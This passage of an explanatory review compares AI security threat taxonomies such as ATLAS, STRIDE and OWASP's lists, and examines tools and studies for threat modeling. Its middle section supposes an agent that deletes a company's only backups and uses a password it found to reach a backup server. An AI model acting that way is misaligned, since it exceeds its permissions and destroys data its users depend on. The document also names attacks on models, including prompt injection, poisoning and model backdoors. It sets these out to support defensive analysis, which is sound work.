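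Incident records are selective because some attacks and failures go unnoticed or unreported. People report a deepfake of a politician because they can see it, but a company may never find out that a competitor has copied its model, and a patient has no way of knowing that someone inferred his presence in a hospital's training data. Huwyler suspects that the counts for bias and drift (a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change) are low because companies tend to keep such failures to themselves. The low count for prompt injection in OWASP's incident records may also reflect missing incidents.

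### Why most comparisons favour their authors

Kiribuchi, Chang, Shen, Huwyler and their colleagues all compared existing taxonomies with one of their own and found that theirs added something. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people build a taxonomy to cover something the others lack, and then naturally check whether the others cover it.

The layout of the comparison explains much of the remaining difference in coverage. If a table's rows are the author's own attacks, the author's scheme covers all of them by construction, and only other schemes can have gaps. Kiribuchi and colleagues' table shows five attacks without a counterpart in ATLAS. A table with ATLAS techniques as rows would show many that their guide lacks, such as the theft of passwords from an agent's configuration. Kiribuchi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their guide as a complement to ATLAS, not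 a replacement.

Counting entries does not solve the problem, because the counts depend mostly on how finely each taxonomy divides its subject. Huwyler lists 53 threats, Cisco lists 40 techniques and *MCP-38* lists 38 threats, but a single OWASP entry, Excessive Agency, matches eight of the threats in *MCP-38*. ATLAS also includes ordinary techniques, such as phishing and stealing passwords from a computer's memory, which make the catalogue longer without adding any attack on a model.

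A fairer test would use attacks that none of the authors had chosen. Researchers could collect every attack on AI reported over the following year, have several people sort them independently under each taxonomy, and record how often they found a specific entry for an attack and how often they agreed. None of these comparisons did this. Until one does, the claimed gaps are more useful than the overall scores, because anyone can check a gap against the current release.

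### Should a catalogue of observed attacks lag behind research?

MITRE has a good defence against some of these complaints, consistent with Mikel Rodriguez's case for working from real incidents. Researchers constantly publish new attacks, and many require more queries or more knowledge of the model than a real attacker would have. Analysts who had to read an entry for each would have less time for the attacks they are likely to face. Waiting before adding an attack also lets MITRE see whether it is different from older ones or a variation on one of them.

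The defence works well for people who monitor a running system, because they can usually add an alert once attackers start to use a technique. It works less well for designers. A company deciding whether to run its model on hardware shared with strangers should know about Rowhammer before anyone uses it against a similar company, since moving the model later could be expensive. Its designers could learn about Rowhammer from the guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues.

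ATLAS also includes some attacks based on research alone, such as membership inference and energy-wasting inputs, which MITRE lists at the feasible level. MITRE therefore can't leave out bit flips or property inference just because nobody has seen criminals use them. It could still argue that they are too difficult or too rare to deserve an entry, but it would have to judge each attack separately.

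Specific entries often arrive later than broad ones. The 2020 matrix mentioned sponge examples, which are inputs that waste energy, but ATLAS had no sub-technique naming them until March 2026. In between, an analyst could have filed such an attack under the broader entry for running up a victim's costs, but had no separate identifier to distinguish a few computationally demanding queries from a flood of simple ones. The distinction matters because, as MITRE notes, a few demanding queries may be harder to detect and block.

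### Harm that no outsider causes

Suppose an employee asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes the company's only backups. The agent had permission to delete files and did roughly what the employee asked, and nobody had hidden an instruction in a document.

Huwyler is right that ATLAS largely excludes failures without an attacker, because MITRE defines all 16 of its tactics by what "the adversary" is trying to do. He thinks these failures often carry higher operational risk than attacks. The 36 incidents of unreliable output in his count, more than a quarter of the total, were failures of this kind.

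The same model mistake can fall inside or outside ATLAS, depending on whether an attacker exploits it. For example, coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. ATLAS has an entry for an attacker who registers the invented name and uploads malware under it, but none for the case where nobody registers the name and a developer loses time looking for the package.

An investigator could still use names from ATLAS. If the agent found a password in a file and used it to reach the backup server, the entry on unsecured credentials describes this quite accurately. But the response to an intruder would not help much, because there is no account to close or malicious document to delete, and the agent may do the same thing again if given a similar task. MITRE stressed in its OpenClaw investigation that the agent can make decisions and act without continuous human oversight,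 yet all four incidents it mapped involved someone attacking the agent.

STRIDE is a little more flexible. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat includes accidents, such as lost backups. Elevation of privilege covers an agent that uses a password nobody gave it, but not one that stays within its permissions and uses them badly. A team that looks for threats by imagining an attacker would probably not think of either kind of agent.

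OWASP's approach suits these cases best because it sorts by weakness. Excessive Agency, for instance, is a problem whether an attacker exploits it or the agent makes a mistake. OWASP's list for agents also includes Rogue Agents, which *MCP-38* matches with two of its threats. The framework by Chang and colleagues has no obvious place for a deleted backup, which is neither an attacker's goal nor harmful content. In Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy, it would probably count as a side effect, one of the unintentional failures.

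Some of the defences work with or without an attacker. Requiring a person's approval before backups can be deleted protects them whether a hidden instruction or a misunderstanding led the agent to try. Others help only against attackers, such as a filter for malicious instructions, which would not have flagged the employee's request.

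## How usable the taxonomies are in practice

A good taxonomy entry for an attack does not help an engineer who has never heard of the taxonomy, cannot tell whether the entry applies to her system, or has no time to read it. Interviews and surveys give some idea of how common these problems are. Most of the other evidence comes from tests of software that applies a taxonomy automatically, and the results are a poor indicator of how well people would apply the same taxonomy.

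### What practitioners know about attacks on their models

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners for *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*. The practitioners often confused machine learning security with ordinary security. They also thought about the security of whole workflows, whereas most academic research is about single models. The confusion is a problem for a catalogue such as ATLAS, because someone who takes machine learning security to mean password protection won't look up model extraction. Thinking in workflows should make STRIDE easier to use, because the data-flow diagrams it relies on show workflows.

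In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that their prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how they perceived the threat. The number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked 21 data scientists and data engineers why companies so rarely defend their models. *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats major"* describes three barriers: employers offered little motivation or training, practitioners could not assess their risk, and company goals favoured other work. A taxonomy could help people assess their risk and might serve as training material, but data scientists would still need time to use it.

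None of these three studies tested a framework. Like Microsoft's survey of 28 organisations, they show the gap in knowledge that a framework has to fill. The student experiments with STRIDE did test a framework, but on ordinary software. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier work on AI threat modeling for not involving real users with real design problems.

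Some practitioners do recommend ATLAS. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated it "Assess" and wrote that it can help teams without a shared vocabulary, who often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Thoughtworks advises many software teams, so its opinion is informed, but it gives no figures or examples.

### Seven people and a healthcare platform

von der Assen and colleagues built a tool called ThreatFinderAI and had seven people try it. The tool combines ATLAS with two other catalogues, one from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and one from OWASP. The user works through seven steps:

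1. Name the most important asset and the property it needs, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. Draw the system using ready-made symbols for AI assets.
3. Let the tool read the list of assets from the drawing.
4. Let the tool look up threats to those assets.
5. Decide which of the suggested threats belong in the threat model.
6. Choose from the countermeasures the tool suggests.
7. If management needs it, estimate the financial risk that remains.

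The user can complete the fourth step without prior knowledge of attacks on machine learning, which is where ordinary STRIDE fell short for the team with the mail filter. An analyst who adds a training data store to her diagram is shown poisoning as a possible threat, even if she has never heard of it.

For the test, four experts analysed a planned platform for sharing clinical data and training models on that data. They compiled threat information by hand and found 44 threats. The seven participants, none of whom reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, then watched a video about the tool and analysed the same platform. Afterwards they rated the tool on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey with a maximum score of 100, and the experts checked the participants' threat models.

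| Participant's degree | Knowledge of AI | Usability score | Found all relevant threats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | Practical | 55 | Yes |
| Data science | Practical | 70 | Yes |
| Software systems | Theoretical | 85 | Yes |
| Software systems | Theoretical | 52.5 | No |
| Information systems | Little or none | 52.5 | No |
| Pharmacy | Little or none | 75 | Yes |
| Law | Little or none | 45 | No |

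The average score is 62, which von der Assen and colleagues call acceptable. The most encouraging result came from the pharmacist, who found every relevant threat despite having trouble identifying the assets.

The test was easier than it sounds, though, because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats already included everything the experts had found. Participants only had to recognise the right threats in a list. Someone who accepted every suggestion could have found all the relevant threats without understanding any of them. Von der Assen and colleagues note that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but they do not report how many irrelevant ones each participant kept. Nobody analysed the platform without the tool for comparison. The summary states that participants identified all potential threats, but by the experts' assessment only four of the seven did.

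### Ninety-six threats for one image classifier

Microsoft's threat modeling tool has the opposite problem from a team that knows too little. At five minutes each, a team would need a full working day to review the 96 threats that the tool proposed for the husky classifier at Embrace The Red, a hobby project that answers one question about a photograph. (The match with ThreatFinderAI's catalogue is a coincidence.)

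The blogger found many of the threats repetitive, and wrote that engineers commonly complain about the noise and the time it takes to review the list. He still valued the list for raising issues he might not have considered. In his post, though, he went back to the main assets and brainstormed with STRIDE instead of working through the list. He chose nine attacks to try out, including altered images, a backdoor in the model file and tampering with the training photographs.

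A long list of threats is easier to use if the tool can filter out irrelevant ones. In a second test of ThreatFinderAI, a systems architect analysed a law firm's plan to draft letters with a language model. The tool found ten assets in his diagram and showed the four that mattered for confidentiality. It suggested six threats to the most important of these, customer information. Since the firm would not train a model on that information, he filtered out threats from the development stage, which left three. One of these already existed in the firm's customer database, so he concentrated on the other two, customer data leaking through the prompt and sensitive text appearing in the output.

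The architect filtered out each threat based on a judgement about the firm. If the firm later decided to train a model on its customers' letters, those threats would matter again, and somebody would have to remember to add them back.

### Language models that sort threats into STRIDE

A language model might do part of the threat modeling for people who find it slow. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave five commercial models the names of six threats to 5G phone networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. They asked with and without worked examples, and with and without internet search. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, used the same six threats to test eight small open models in 52 configurations. Some of these models had extra training on telecommunications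 or security texts.

Six threats and six categories make 36 yes-or-no answers. The answer key has 14 yeses and 22 noes, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 61% of the time. The F1 score is a fairer measure, because it combines precision and recall and is zero for a program that always answers "no". The table compares some of the results with the scores of two trivial rules.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
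|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 61% | 0% |
| Always answer "yes" | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 study, average without examples or internet | 63% | 52% |
| 2025 study, average with both | 71% | About 62% |
| 2026 study, best configuration | 72% | 69% |

The best model in the 2025 study reached 72% accuracy, averaged over all the ways of asking, but always answering "no" would have reached 61%. In the 2026 study, the main score was F1 with a deduction for unusable answers, and only 8 of the 52 configurations scored higher than a program that always answers "yes". The extra training on security and telecommunications texts gave no consistent advantage.

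Some of the correct classifications were also easy. In the 2025 study, every model given examples but no internet access correctly classified an attack that forces a phone onto weaker security, but one of the examples was a nearly identical attack with the same answer. In the 2026 study, the description of an eavesdropping attack included the names of all three correct categories, which were information disclosure, spoofing and tampering.

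Conversely, some answers marked wrong were arguably right. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that phones register with. All the models in the 2025 study labelled this spoofing, which fits STRIDE's usual definition. The answer key lists only information disclosure, because it is based on what the phone's user loses. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy attribute the mismatch to the models taking the wrong perspective, but acknowledge that their key may not be the only valid one.

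The small models failed more clearly, by giving unusable answers. Pourhanifeh and colleagues describe blank replies, computer code, invented categories and explanations that contradicted the chosen label. In one configuration, 70% of the answers were unusable. No model ever flagged an answer as uncertain, so a user would have to check every answer.

These studies provide only a little evidence about machine learning systems. None of the six threats is an attack on a model, and the models only had to sort threats the researchers supplied, not find them. The results are also a poor guide to today's best models, because the 2025 study used models that their makers have since replaced and the 2026 study used small ones by design.

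The disagreement over the answer key is more relevant. A stronger model would probably give fewer blank or contradictory answers, but the published variants of STRIDE differ on whether a jailbreak is tampering or elevation of privilege. The model's score on such attacks would therefore still depend on whose definitions the examiner used.

### AegisShield's mapping rate

Grofsky (2025) had a language model write the threats as well as sort them. His tool, AegisShield, takes a description of a system, generates threats under each STRIDE category and looks for matching techniques in ATT&CK. It also suggests defences and adds DREAD scores. A run takes less than ten minutes, and Grofsky hopes this will help small organisations without security staff.

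He ran the tool 30 times on each of 15 published case studies, which produced 8,100 threats. The tool matched 6,921 of them, or 85.4%, with an ATT&CK technique. The rate was highest for spoofing, at 94.0%, and lowest for repudiation, at 73.5%.

To match threats to techniques, the language model proposes search terms for each threat, and the tool looks for them in ATT&CK's data. The 85.4% mapping rate is the share of threats for which this search returned a technique, whether or not the technique was correct. Grofsky's results don't include how many were correct.

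The spammer who files false reports uses his own real account. If a tool matched this threat with ATT&CK's technique for abusing valid accounts, the threat would count as mapped. But the technique is mainly about intruders who use other people's credentials, so an analyst who followed it would look for stolen passwords, which this spammer doesn't need.

Leaving a threat unmapped can also be correct. One of Grofsky's examples is a user who denies having looked at sensitive data, and he explains that repudiation is often a legal matter with no attack technique behind it. A more careful tool might therefore map a smaller share of threats than AegisShield. For attacks on models, ATT&CK would often be the wrong catalogue to search.

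The language model also invented identifiers for 93 threats, about 1% of the total, and Grofsky counted these threats as unmapped. Invented identifiers are the least dangerous mistakes because a program can catch them by checking whether each identifier exists, while a real identifier for the wrong technique would pass that check.

His comparison with human experts has a similar weakness. He counted a run as a success if a text-similarity program rated at least one of its threats as close in meaning to one of the experts' threats. More than half of the runs in every case study met this standard. But a run produced about 18 threats, and one match doesn't show how many of the experts' threats the tool missed. Only about 7% of all comparisons between a generated threat and an expert's threat reached the required similarity, although a low figure is expected when most pairs describe different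 threats.

AegisShield's threat descriptions were easier to read than the experts', but by less than one US school grade. That difference would help a busy manager only a little, and it would matter little if the threats were wrong.

### Turning ATLAS into rules

ATLAS links techniques to mitigations but does not rank them. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, turned those links into rules that a program can check, so that two people with the same evidence and settings get the same result. They used ATLAS version 5.1.1, and their tests covered 54 techniques.

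ATLAS alone was not enough for this. A mitigation such as limiting queries is general advice, and a program needs to know what counts as having followed it. Huang and colleagues therefore had to add four things:

- 62 controls, each of which an assessor scores from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) by looking at files, logs or settings
- a table that says which controls make up each mitigation, and which of them are mandatory and which can compensate for one another
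- a division of each technique's mitigations into core and optional ones
- a rating from 0 to 3 of the harm a successful attack would do

The program first works out how strong each mitigation is. If *A* is the set of mandatory controls and *B* the set of compensating ones, the strength is

min(lowest score in *A*, highest score in *B*).

Suppose the company with the mail filter wants to limit the queries that customers send to its API. Access control is mandatory and scores 2. Rate limits score 1 and abuse detection scores 3, and because either can compensate for the other, the higher score counts. The mitigation's strength is the lower of 2 and 3, which is 2. If anyone could use the API without a key, access control would score 0, and so would the whole mitigation, however good the detection was.

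The program then rates how feasible each technique is for an attacker, and stops at the first row that applies.

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | At least one core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | At least one core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
| 0 (lowest) | All core mitigations have strength 3, and all optional ones have at least 2 |

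If limiting queries is the only core mitigation against model extraction and every optional mitigation has a strength of at least 1, the technique gets a 1.

Huang and colleagues ran 302 checks on the rules using a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples. They confirmed, among other things, that every set of scores produces a result and that improving a control never makes an attack look easier. The checks give an auditor useful assurance, but only about the rules' logic. A technique rated 0 could still work if the mitigation is weaker against real attackers than the assessor thinks.

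The scores also depend on who assigns them. Two assessors separately scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects and agreed exactly on 60% of the scores. All but one of the disagreements were by a single level, and Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to change the results much. That seems too optimistic, because in 7 of the 12 disagreements only one assessor gave a 0, and a 0 for a mandatory control in a core mitigation automatically puts the technique at the highest level.

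The table that links controls to mitigations has an even larger effect. When the researchers treated every control as mandatory, all 54 techniques got the highest rating in all five projects they assessed, both before and after improvements. A company could therefore make its system look better or worse by changing the table. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, give each set of choices a version number, and recommend logging the reasons for every change.

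The tested version is incomplete as a ranking of risks because the researchers gave every technique the same harm rating of 2. This was reasonable, since they could not know how the public projects were being used, but it means the ranking reflects only how well a project is defended against each technique. A company would have to decide for itself whether losing its model is worse than letting through a fraudulent invoice.

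### Choosing a framework for the task

Nobody has compared the frameworks by having practitioners apply them to the same task, so the table is based on the frameworks' design and the limited evidence above.

| Task | Where to start | What to add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | A data-flow diagram and STRIDE | Microsoft's 2019 questions about training data; OWASP's lists for language models and agents | The team may miss attacks it has never heard of |
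| Red-team planning | ATLAS case studies | NIST's categories of attacker knowledge and capability | Past cases favour attacks that are easy to test |
| Detection | ATLAS together with ATT&CK | Records of queries, training data and agents' tool use | Some steps happen on the attacker's own computer |
| Reporting to management | OWASP's short lists | The company's own estimate of the harm | A short list leaves out attacks that may matter to the company |

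In a design review, the people who know the system are usually not security specialists, so a short method suits them better than a catalogue of well over a hundred techniques. They can use STRIDE to find the ordinary threats and choose defences, and the added questions to cover cases such as false user reports. An asset-based tool like ThreatFinderAI could also serve this purpose if somebody on the team is willing to cut down its list of suggestions.

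A red team needs attacks laid out as a sequence of steps, which ATLAS case studies provide. The team can use NIST's categories to decide whether its testers should start with an ordinary account, some control over the training data or full knowledge of the model. It can also use the results of a design review. For the threats he wanted to test, the blogger at Embrace The Red noted what a tester might try, such as retraining the model with a backdoor and checking whether anyone could prove who had done it.

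An analyst working on detection can tag alerts with ATLAS and ATT&CK identifiers to follow an intruder from a stolen password to the model. She should begin with the techniques that leave traces in her logs. For the mail filter, those traces include unusual queries from a customer and a burst of reports from new accounts.

Managers mostly want to know what could happen, how bad it would be and what to spend money on. A short list in plain language is a good start, and a severity standard such as Microsoft's bug bar helps with individual flaws. The rules by Huang and colleagues can show whether defences have improved since the last report, as long as nobody has changed the settings.

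Financial estimates need more care. For the law firm, ThreatFinderAI simulated the cost of losing customers after a data leak. The inputs were at most five such losses in ten years, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. The tool's pessimistic result was about 2.67 million francs, but five losses at the highest cost total only 2.5 million. The inputs were 90% ranges, so a worse outcome is possible, but it should be much rarer than the one-in-five case that the tool labels pessimistic. This suggests an error or an unstated assumption in the simulation. A manager who saw only the final figure could not notice the discrepancy, so the report should also show the input estimates.
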